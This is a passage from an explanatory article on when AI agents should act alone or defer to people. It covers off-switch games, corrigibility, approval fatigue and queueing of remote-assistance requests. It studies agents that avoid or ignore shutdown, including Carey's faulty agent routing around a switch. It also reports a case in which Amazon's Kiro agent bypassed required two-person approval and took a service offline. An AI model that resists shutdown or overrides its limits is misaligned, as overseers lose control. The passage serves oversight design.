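4. It plans a route that takes the remaining uncertainty into account.

The second and third steps use the formula

*P*(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(*βV*)

where *V* is the average true reward that the agent would earn on the test maps by following the stated objective, and *β* is how good the agent assumes Alice is at choosing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true objective. Because the test maps had no lava, an objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there. Alice's choice can't distinguish between them, so the agent remains uncertain about lava while learning that Alice prefers dirt to grass.

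*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the designer as knowing the true reward implicitly. The method requires only that the reward she writes down leads to nearly the right behaviour in her tests, even if she can't write down her actual goal.

#### Caution or a question

Uncertainty about the lava doesn't by itself keep the robot out of it. Suppose a direct route takes 4 steps and crosses an unfamiliar patch of ground, while a detour around it takes 10. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, and crossing the patch is equally likely to change the reward by −100, 0 or +100.

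| How the agent decides | Route | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the stated objective literally | Direct | −4 |
| Averages over the possible objectives | Direct | −4 |
| Plans for the worst possible objective | Detour | −10 |
| Asks what the ground is worth, then decides | Depends on the answer | 27.3, minus the cost of asking |

Averaging over what the designer might want makes no difference here because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent plan for the worst case. They note that this also keeps the agent away from good surprises, such as a pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. In the example, asking works better than averaging or planning for the worst case because the agent can avoid the lava and still collect the gold.

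#### What the tests showed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had lava, which covered 5% of the ground. In the simplest tests, the agent had a direct indicator for each kind of ground, including lava. In the harder tests, it had only 50 numbers describing each square, with no indicator built for lava.

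The cautious agent entered lava less often than one that took the stated objective literally. Both agents did worse when the designer's software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal agent did worse because the software sometimes labelled lava as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the cautious agent did worse because it had to infer the true objective from routes planned on the classified map. This made it harder to find an objective that matched those routes and to estimate how uncertain that objective was.

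The evidence comes from small maps with simple objectives, and no human designers took part. For the method to work, its candidate objectives must also include one close to the true objective. If the agent describes ground only by its colour, it may have no way to represent what Alice wants.

### Assistance games

An assistance game extends this idea from a single written objective to everything a person says and does. A person and an agent share one goal, but only the person knows what it is. The agent's reward is the outcome's value to the person, so it benefits from learning about the goal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) cites earlier work that favours this approach because one policy covers both learning and acting. The agent can ask a question when the answer would improve its next action, and the person can act in ways that teach the agent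 about the goal.

An agent can't always infer a user's goal by watching what they do. Suppose a user declines a client's call at 7 pm, and their assistant thinks it equally likely that they want to protect family evenings or avoid that client. If declining is the only sensible response under both goals, the assistant learns nothing about which goal they have. But suppose a user who wants to avoid the client would be equally happy to reply by email, and so declines only half the time. Then seeing the user decline raises the probability of the family goal from 50% to 67%.

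*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. Suppose every action that is best for the person's true goal is also best for a second goal. Then seeing the person take one of those actions can't make the agent certain of the true goal, even if the person never makes a mistake. The assistant would learn more from a choice where the best action differs between the two goals, such as whether to accept a call from a different client at the same hour.

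### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to analyze when an agent has a reason to let a person stop it. The agent can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off.

Suppose the agent believes the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows the action's true value.

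- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The agent should wait, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Waiting gains it an average of 3 over acting at once, because the person's decision prevents that much harm.

In general, if *U* is the value of the action and the person always judges correctly, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

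Δ = min{ *E*[*U* | *U* > 0] *P*(*U* > 0), *E*[−*U* | *U* < 0] *P*(*U* < 0) }

The first term is what the agent would lose by switching itself off, and the second is what it would lose by acting. In the example the terms are 7 and 3, so Δ is 3. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

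The result depends on a link between the person's decision and the value of the action. If lightning switched the agent off half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 4, and the agent would do better to act. The model also assumes that the person's attention is free and that the decision arises only once.

#### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

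0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10 = 7 − 10*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below 0.3. This condition is the basic rule for handing over, with *p* = 0.3, *h* = *e*, *L* = 10 and no cost of asking. If asking costs 1, the person has to be wrong less than 20% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's goal is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

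One model of human error assumes that people err less often when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. If *β* is 5, the person decides wrongly about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. A tired reviewer may not fit this model, and may make serious mistakes as often as trivial ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this kind of assumption typically unrealistic and works out the agent's best choice for any pattern of human error.

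*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) questions whether an agent should always obey. In the paper's model, a person gives an agent a series of orders, and the agent learns about the person's goal from them. The paper proves that always obeying is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, an agent with a correct model of the person does better by sometimes disobeying.

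A car can reasonably refuse to let a child switch on manual driving by accident, but an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in snow should get control. The proof doesn't help a designer distinguish the two cases, because it assumes that the agent already has a correct model of how people make mistakes. Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should err on the side of obedience until such models are much better.

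#### Agents that become certain

The agent's reason to wait shrinks as it becomes surer of the goal. The table uses the same ±10 action and a person who is wrong 5% of the time:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 9.5 |

Above 95%, the agent does better acting alone, because it is less likely to be wrong than the person. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the agent likewise obeyed less often as it learned the goal, until it followed only the orders that were best.

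One reply is that the person should want this, as long as the agent really is that reliable. But if it estimates 99% and the true figure is 70%, it acts and earns 4 when waiting would have earned 6.5.

A designer could try to prevent this by making the agent doubt everything, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra doubt made the agent less useful as well as more willing to accept correction. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra doubt grew with the number of actions it could choose from. For example, an agent that is unsure about every possible schedule can't work out which one to propose.

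The game also makes the person the agent's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide alone. An assistant with access to years of its user's email may have such a source.

#### Errors in the agent's model

Even an uncertain agent can ignore a person if its uncertainty leaves out the thing that is wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a sign error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.)

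The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. But in 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign in the agent's reward function, so it calculates +54 where the true value is −50. A faulty agent therefore expects at least 2 from the risky action and takes it whatever the person recommends.

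Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. The agent still loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, and even perfect choices in the other 95% gain only 1.45. If the agent always shuts down on command, the person can recommend the safe action and press the switch if the agent takes the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent draws correct conclusions from the person's behaviour. Carey argues that programmers are unlikely to get every part of a complex agent's reasoning right, and that a shutdown command should depend only on one small piece of software that they can check thoroughly.

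A fixed override also has a weakness, because the agent may be able to avoid it. In another of Carey's examples, the faulty agent can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, and takes it. A large reward for shutting down causes even a correct agent to shut down instead of working. A reward equal to what the agent expected from continuing removes the motive to resist, but the agent will still avoid the switch if doing so brings even a small benefit. The override therefore has to work everywhere the agent can go.

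Milli and colleagues studied agents whose model of the person's goal was missing some of the features the person cared about. These agents obeyed less than they should have, because orders based on a missing feature looked like mistakes. For example, an assistant that considers only the length of meetings may treat a request to keep a short lunch with an old friend as an error, because its model leaves out the friendship. Agents whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, which is the safer error.

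Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features. An agent using one of the learning methods they studied should nearly always follow a person's first order. If it would reject that order, its model is probably missing a feature, and the agent should obey.

#### Private information

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows which version of an operating system the computer runs, but the agent doesn't. The agent has obtained some code and knows whether it is legacy or modern, but the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

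| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1. The agent can raise this to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern.

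An agent that shares the user's goal can have a reason not to wait for the user, even if the user never makes a mistake. Running legacy code without asking does little harm when that is the wrong choice, and the user can't tell which code they would be approving.

The agent could fix this by telling the user which code it has. The user could then refuse both harmful combinations, for an average of 2, and the agent could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the agent can communicate everything it has observed. But they also construct cases in which a partial remedy, either giving the user more information or letting the agent send a slightly richer message, makes the best agent wait less often. If both sides play as well as possible, the shared result never gets worse in these cases, but the user makes fewer of the decisions.

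The model still assumes a fully rational person, answers that take no time or effort, a single decision and a shared goal. If the person ignores what the agent's decision to wait reveals, giving them more information could make the result worse. An approval request should therefore include what the agent has learned. For example, "This code works only on version 2.0. May I run it?" gives the user a necessary fact that "May I run this code?" leaves out.

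### Working towards a goal nobody can define

In these models, the person knows the value of each option. A client looking at floor plans may not know it yet, so a designer also has to make the options easier to judge.

#### Samples and comparisons

Simon explains that architects build models and renderings partly because these predict the finished building better than other means do. They also reveal relations between parts that even the architect can't see in the plans. An agent can show a user two draft schedules for the week for the same reason. A user who couldn't define a balanced week may see at once that one draft leaves no evening free. But a draft shows only some properties of the result. It won't show how tired the user will be by Thursday, just as a model of a house won't show whether the roof will leak.

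Comparing two samples is often easier than rating one, and a few well-chosen comparisons can be enough. Suppose an assistant has eight drafts that range from no weekend work to seven hours of it, and the user likes a draft less the further it is from the ideal amount. The assistant can find the best draft with three comparisons. It first asks the user to choose between the fourth and fifth drafts, which rules out half of them, and then repeats this with the middle pair of those that remain until one is left.

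The drafts in each pair should differ in only one important way. If one has less weekend work and moves a family dinner, the agent can't tell from the user's choice which difference mattered. Developers of language models use comparisons on a much larger scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a neural network to people's choices and use its output as the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives this reward as an example of a proxy, and it can still have the omissions described earlier.

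The agent also has to interpret a rejection correctly. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish feedback on a particular action from feedback on a general preference, a mistaken guess about the goal, or the limits of acceptable help. "Don't move my Tuesday class" could apply to this week or to every week. They add that an agent needs to recognise when it cannot represent what the person is trying to teach. One sign of this is repeated rejections that fit no pattern, in which case the agent should ask for the reason instead of producing another draft.

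#### Approval at set points

Requests for approval, like checks on a long task, can come too often or too late. Simon quotes a description of how the British navy designed a battleship in the early twentieth century, which shows a middle course:

1. The senior officers stated the general features they wanted, such as speed, range and armour.
2. The naval designers prepared several rough schemes with estimates of size and cost.
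3. The officers agreed on the general lines of the ship before detailed work began.
4. Specialists designed the engines, guns and other parts. Where their requirements conflicted, they met to agree on the compromises that would harm the ship least.
5. The officers' board received the completed design for approval.

About fourteen departments took part, but the senior officers had to make decisions at only a few points. The second and third steps matter most for an agent, because rough schemes let people choose while it is still easy to change direction. Similarly, an assistant planning a week could show its user two outlines before it contacts anyone else, then check back if two commitments clash.

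Checkpoints set in advance don't cover every decision that needs approval. Mirsky and colleagues note that a user may accept an assistant moving a routine appointment but not cancelling an important meeting. The assistant should therefore also stop for approval before an action that would be hard to reverse, wherever it falls in the plan.

#### People who disagree

The assistance game has one person with one goal, but a house usually has to suit several people. Suppose three members of a family can afford a garden, a study or a larger pool of savings:

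| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Garden | Study | Savings |
| Ben | Study | Savings | Garden |
| Carla | Savings | Garden | Study |

Two of the three people prefer a garden to a study, two prefer a study to savings, and two prefer savings to a garden. Whichever option the agent proposes, a majority prefers another. If the agent holds two votes in turn, the winner depends on which two options it puts to a vote first.

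More information about what each person wants won't resolve this, because the agent already has their full rankings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a long line of work in economics to argue that individual preferences alone can't determine what a group should do. The group also has to decide together which values to pursue, and the outcome will conflict with some members' own values.

An agent shouldn't make that judgement by choosing a formula and presenting the result as what the family wants. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a single combined recommendation can hide whose priorities won out. They also point out that different disagreements need different responses. If Ana and Ben disagree about what a garden would cost, the agent can find out. If they disagree about whether a garden matters more than a study, it can show them what they would give up with each option and look for a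 compromise, such as a smaller garden with a desk in the spare room.

If no compromise works, the decision belongs to whoever has the authority to make it. Contracts often rely on a court or another third party to fill gaps the parties can't resolve themselves, and a family or company can agree in advance on who will decide. The agent needs to know who that is before a disagreement arises, since the people involved may find it just as hard to agree on who should choose.

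## Making the request so that the person can decide well

Once an agent knows who should make a decision, it still has to put the decision to that person in a way they can handle. A sensible question can fail because it arrives too late, joins a long queue, or looks like the fifty harmless ones before it. An agent can avoid most of these failures by working through five steps:

1. Look for the answer in places it can already reach.
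2. Get into a state in which it can wait.
3. Ask someone who is able to answer, early enough for them to think.
4. Show that person what the decision depends on.
5. Plan for no reply, and for a wrong one.

This order suits an agent with time to spare. A car with an unknown object ahead should slow down before it does anything else.

### Look for the answer first

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information. In the main example, the agent must choose a supplier for a manager who hasn't stated the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, the agent can search those records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it is pending.

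Suppose the records hold the answer with probability 0.3, and a search finds it with probability 0.8 if it is there. In 1,000 such cases, 300 have the answer on record and the first search finds 240 of them, a success rate of 24%. Of the remaining 760 cases, only 60 have an answer on record. A second search finds 48 of those, so it succeeds about 6% of the time. A third succeeds about 1% of the time.

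In general, if *r* is the probability that the records hold the answer and *s* is the probability that a search finds it when it is there, the next search after *k* failures succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *rs*(1 − *s*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *s*)^*k*)

Each failure is evidence that the answer isn't there, so an agent that keeps rereading the same files is usually wasting its time.

Whether a search is worthwhile also depends on how long the person will take to reply. Suppose the agent has finished its other work and sent its question, but the manager is free in only one period out of four, so the average wait is four periods. If each period of delay counts as a loss of 1 and the manager's time to answer counts as a loss of 0.5, finding the answer saves 4.5. The first search is then worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 and the second about 0.28. If running a search counts as a loss of 0.5, the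 agent should search once and then wait for the manager.

#### When to ask before searching

An agent doesn't always need to delay asking in order to look for the answer itself. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the best time to ask depends on how bad it is to notify the person compared with one period's delay. If notifying is up to 1.5 times as bad, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 3 times as bad, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8 times as bad, after three.

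The agent should also tend to ask sooner if it has other work to do. If it still has to calculate shipping costs, for example, it can do that while it waits for an answer, whereas searching the records would take time away from the calculation. An agent with no other work should search the records first, because it loses nothing by doing so. In one setting that Wang and colleagues analyse, adding a single unit of other work raises the chance that the person ends up answering from 50% to 75%, with the agent following the best possible policy in both cases.

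An agent should withdraw its question if it finds the answer itself. In the same setting, being able to withdraw questions lowers the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, but again raises the chance that a human answers from 50% to 75%. An agent that can withdraw a question has more reason to ask early, and people answer some of those early questions before the agent's search succeeds.

In the model, every successful search gives a correct answer, but a real record may be out of date. A manager who accepted a six-week wait for the last order may need the next one in two weeks. An agent that relies on an old record should name that record in its report so that the manager can object.

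### Reach a state that can wait

An agent should wait for a human's answer in what Zilberstein calls a live state, where it can still reach its goal with human help, rather than in a dead end. A Mars rover with a flat battery and no way to recharge it is in a dead end because no instruction from Earth can help it. A software agent reaches a dead end when it deletes the only copy of the data it needs.

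Zilberstein calls a semi-autonomous system strong if it includes human actions in its plans and always stays in a live state. Otherwise, the system is weak. The definition assumes that people respond eventually, but they may be slow or make mistakes.

Whether a machine is strong or weak can depend on what we assume about people. Suppose a hospital robot carries a blood sample that stays usable for 12 hours. If staff always respond within 4 hours, the robot can stop anywhere and wait. But if it gets stuck on a Friday evening and nobody comes until Monday, the sample is useless and the robot can't reach its goal. To be strong on weekends, the robot would need to put the sample in a refrigerator before risking getting stuck. Zilberstein similarly suggests building in actions that give people more time to step in.

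A live state can still be a bad place to wait, because the definition covers only the system's own goal. A driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane is in a live state, since it can finish its trip once somebody answers, but it may be blocking an ambulance. A designer needs a second condition that limits the harm to others during the wait.

### Ask the right person in time

A person who has just looked up from something else may be able to answer a simple question at once, but not take over a moving car. Zilberstein cites research finding that drivers don't slow down enough for a curve unless they look across it 5 to 8 seconds before reaching it. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 140 to 220 metres in that time.

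That figure covers only looking at the road. A person who was reading also has to notice the request, put the book down and take hold of the wheel. If this takes 10 seconds and they then need 8 seconds to look ahead, a car at 100 km/h has to ask at least 500 metres before the curve. Zilberstein adds that transferring control can be dangerous in fairly dense traffic or where pedestrians may suddenly appear, so the car may have to ask even earlier, on a quieter stretch.

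#### A planner for passing control of a car

*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) describes a two-level planner for a car that can drive itself on some roads but needs a person on others.

At each intersection, the upper level chooses which road to take and who should drive next. The lower level handles the seconds when control passes between the driver and the car. It is a partially observable Markov decision process, the same kind of model that Rosenthal and colleagues used for robots that ask for directions. The hidden state is the driver's condition, such as whether they are distracted, which the car can judge only through noisy sensors. The lower level also tracks the time remaining and the last message it sent. It can send another message, more insistent each time, or abort the transfer and pull over.

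When the upper level compares routes, it uses the chance that a transfer will succeed. Suppose one route takes 30 minutes but requires the driver to take over, and another takes 36 minutes with the car driving all the way. A failed transfer adds 20 minutes at the side of the road. If transfers fail 10% of the time, the first route takes 32 minutes on average and is the better choice. If the driver is drowsy and transfers fail half the time, the first route takes 40 minutes on average, so the car should choose the second route and not ask the driver to take over.

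The route planner in Wray's *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019) first finds the fastest route, then allows a limited number of extra seconds if a slower route avoids having a tired person drive or lets the car drive itself on more of the roads it can handle. In the basic rule, tiredness raises *h*, the person's chance of deciding wrongly.

The two-level design is meant to guarantee that whoever has control can always drive on the current road. Wray and colleagues report that the combined model meets the requirements for this guarantee, and they tested it on road data from ten cities. But road data can't show whether real drivers respond to the messages the way they do in the model.

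The guarantee also depends on two assumptions. First, the car can always abort a transfer safely by pulling over, which isn't true on a narrow bridge or in a tunnel. Second, the human can drive on every road. A driver who grabs the wheel without understanding what is ahead therefore counts as a success in the model.

#### Several agents that share one person

One person may oversee many agents, and answering one then delays the answers to the others. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two coding agents have stopped and need answers from the same person. One asks which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

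It seems natural to rank the questions by urgency, but Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated for each task separately always gives the best order. Their example has three tasks:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only agents A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first because its request is more urgent. If agent C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed. Agent A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free to answer C.

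Finding the best plan for all the tasks together quickly becomes too hard as their number grows. The policy that Wang and colleagues propose uses smaller problems instead:

1. For each task, it calculates the lowest expected cost if that task had a person to itself.
2. For each pair of tasks, it calculates the lowest expected cost if the two shared one person. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's "price of shared attention".
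3. It estimates the cost of the whole set by adding all the single costs and all the prices.
4. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

Suppose two tasks are waiting, only the person can help, and the person is free half the time. The second task waits two extra periods on average. If each period of delay does 4 units of harm for one task and 1 unit for the other, the task with the less harmful delay should come second, and its extra wait does 2 units of harm on average.

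Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, which were small enough to calculate the best possible result. The policy's cost was 0.07% above the best on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. The average savings compared with common rules were much larger:

| Rule | Average saving from the new policy |
|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18% |
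| Search once, then ask | 29% |
| Always ask, in random order | 31% |

Most of this saving comes from having each agent weigh searching against asking, even as if it had the person to itself. The new policy, which also accounts for the agents sharing the person's attention, saved only another 1.1% on average over agents that did this. The extra saving was greater in larger groups, reaching 12.1% with 48 tasks. A designer with three or four agents could therefore get most of the benefit from a good rule for when each agent should ask.

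Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out the purchasing task, with a script in place of the manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was always available, the new policy did exactly the same as always asking. When searching was still expensive but the manager was available a quarter of the time, the policy saved 11.2% compared with agents that ignored each other. That saving varied widely between the ten sets of tasks, but calculations from the model predicted a similar average of 9.4%.

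In all these tests, every human answer was correct. The policy also requires an estimate of how often the person is available. In a separate set of simulations, when this estimate was 20 percentage points too low, the average gap between the policy's result and the best result rose from 0.10% to 0.74%, and the largest gap rose to about 10%.

### When every agent asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and police officers had to direct traffic in some places.

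Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 traffic lights that had lost power that day, but their requests for staff to confirm how to treat a light created a backlog that added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages, but this time many requests came at once.

Fortune describes cars that stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, while other drivers swerved around them. One resident saw five at the intersection outside his home. Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

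Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would explain. He also notes that some of the cars were blocking each other, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. As with the three tasks above, the right order depends on everything else that is waiting.

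#### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo's account doesn't say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited, but an invented queue shows how quickly a backlog can build up. Suppose one person answers 120 requests an hour on average, or one every 30 seconds. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer to answer than others. Under the standard model of such a queue, the mean time from a request to its answer is 60/(120 − *λ*) minutes, where *λ* is the number of requests per hour:

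| Requests per hour | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 minute |
| 100 | 3 minutes |
| 110 | 6 minutes |
| 118 | 30 minutes |
| 300 | No limit: the backlog grows by 180 an hour |

At 100 requests an hour, the person is busy 83% of the time and the system seems to work well, but 18% more requests would make the average wait ten times as long.

If 300 requests arrive in an hour and the person can clear 120, about 180 cars are left waiting, and a new request takes about an hour and a half to reach the person. If requests then fall back to 100 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes nine hours to clear.

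The company could add staff, and three people could handle 300 requests an hour. But it would have to find them immediately, and they would have little to do most of the time. Another option is to stop asking when the queue is long, since a check that is worth a three-minute wait may not be worth a ninety-minute wait in an intersection.

The third solution is to answer the question once for all the cars. They were sending much the same request for the same reason, so one decision about how to treat dark signals in the affected area could have replaced hundreds of separate confirmations. Waymo's main change takes a similar approach. It now sends its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. Waymo also said it would revise its emergency plans and continue to update its training for police and firefighters.

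Fewer confirmations mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. A self-driving car may be right to cross most intersections with failed traffic lights without asking, but still need help at one where an officer is waving traffic through. It would make sense to save the staff's time for cases like that.

People outside the companies can't easily judge whether staffing is adequate. All seven driverless-car companies that Senator Markey's office questioned in 2026 refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Without that number, nobody else can work out how close a fleet normally comes to overloading its remote staff.

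### Show what the decision needs

An agent may be harder to help if it rarely needs help. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is an essay rather than an experiment. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the cases the designers couldn't automate. Those are often the hardest, and the operator now gets less practice for them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 695 reported incidents, including some in which people stopped supervising an agent while it was still working as expected.

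The agent can't assume that the person has been following along. Its request has to supply the background they missed and still be short enough to read.

#### What people do with routine approvals

Coding agents often have the opposite problem, because they ask for approval so many times that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company measured it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an artificial test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual permission requests.

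Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The automated check also blocked nearly all the commands that people refused. People caught only six that it missed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

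Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They would answer about 7,350 requests for each dangerous command they stop, which would take about ten hours at five seconds per request.

These figures come from a company explaining why it made its own product the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose from a bad command than a real user would. The catch rate also leaves out the safe commands that an automated check blocks by mistake. Willison, who writes a blog about software, accepts that asking people for approval every few steps isn't safe, but notes that the check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

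Usage data show a similar pattern. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, though most of the requests are probably harmless. About half of active command-line users have also written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. A designer who adds requests to improve safety may therefore end up with less real human review.

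Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for approval. This must be partly because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single permission request, and users may just want something changed. Still, the rate suggests that people read requests about things they care about and can judge. An agent that needs ten permissions to carry out one plan could ask for approval of the plan, then ask again only if it has to do something the plan didn't cover.

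#### What to put in the request

In the purchasing example, an agent could ask "What is the maximum lead time?" The manager may not have a number in mind, and would have to look up the suppliers to choose one. A better request is:

"The cheapest pump costs £8,200 and takes six weeks to arrive. The next cheapest costs £9,100 and takes two. Earlier orders don't give a maximum delivery time. Is six weeks acceptable? Both quotes expire on Friday at noon. If I don't hear from you by then, I won't order either."

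The manager can now decide without opening anything else. The message lists the options, how they differ, and where the agent has already looked. It also gives a deadline and states what will happen if the manager doesn't answer. If six weeks is unacceptable, the manager will see at once that the choice costs £900.

A request to approve a command should describe the command's effect as well as show the command. A person who sees only a line of code with a folder name in it may approve it out of habit. "This permanently deletes 4,000 files, and there is no backup" is much harder to approve without thinking, as long as the agent doesn't attach a similar warning to every request.

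### Plan for no reply or a wrong one

Before an agent asks a person for a decision, its designer should choose what it will do if nobody answers, even if that is only to keep waiting. A time limit alone isn't enough, because it can force the agent to make the decision it wasn't fit to make, as the cancelled meetings in Electric Elves show.

The default, which is what the agent does if nobody answers, should be something it could have justified doing without asking. If nobody approves an email, the agent can leave it as a draft. If a disk is nearly full and nobody says which files to delete, it can pause the job that is filling the disk. If the harm from waiting keeps growing, the agent should ask someone else. If two people each have an independent 70% chance of replying in time, asking both raises the chance of a reply to 91%.

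#### The school bus in Austin

A wrong reply can be worse than none. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the law requires traffic to stop.

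The Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. It then asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, including one that followed the Waymo car. Nobody crashed. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

The car had rightly stopped before it asked for help, and waiting until the bus left would have done little harm. A mistaken "yes" would have delayed it briefly, while a mistaken "no" sent it past the bus when children might have been crossing the road. An agent in that position should need much stronger evidence to move than to stay stopped.

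In this example, I use the same invented figures as for the object in the road: the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and remote workers are right 95% of the time. If one worker answers "No", there is still a 32% chance that the signals are active. A second, independent "No" lowers it to about 2.4%. If passing a bus with active signals does 1,000 times as much harm as waiting another minute, the car should stay where it is in both cases.

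The wording may also have contributed to the error, though whether it did is unknown. The question covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" could mean that either condition fails, so the car can't compare the answer with what its cameras show. "Are the stop arms on this bus out?" would be easier to answer and to check.

An organisation can require two people to approve any action that nobody can undo, but this works only if the software enforces it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a 2025 case in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. That access let it bypass the two-person approval that Amazon required for such changes, so nobody had the chance to approve or reject what it did. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

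## Reviewing the record and adjusting how much the agent decides alone

A designer can't get an agent's handover rule right at first, because they have to guess how often the agent will be wrong, how good people's answers will be and how long those answers will take. After a few weeks, the record of past decisions can replace some of these guesses. It may show that the agent should make more decisions alone, or fewer.

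### Scoring handovers

Each past decision belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the agent needed help and whether it asked. Suppose the delivery agent makes 1,000 decisions, needs help with 50 and asks 80 times:

| | Asked | Acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Needed help | 40 | 10 |
| Did not need help | 40 | 910 |

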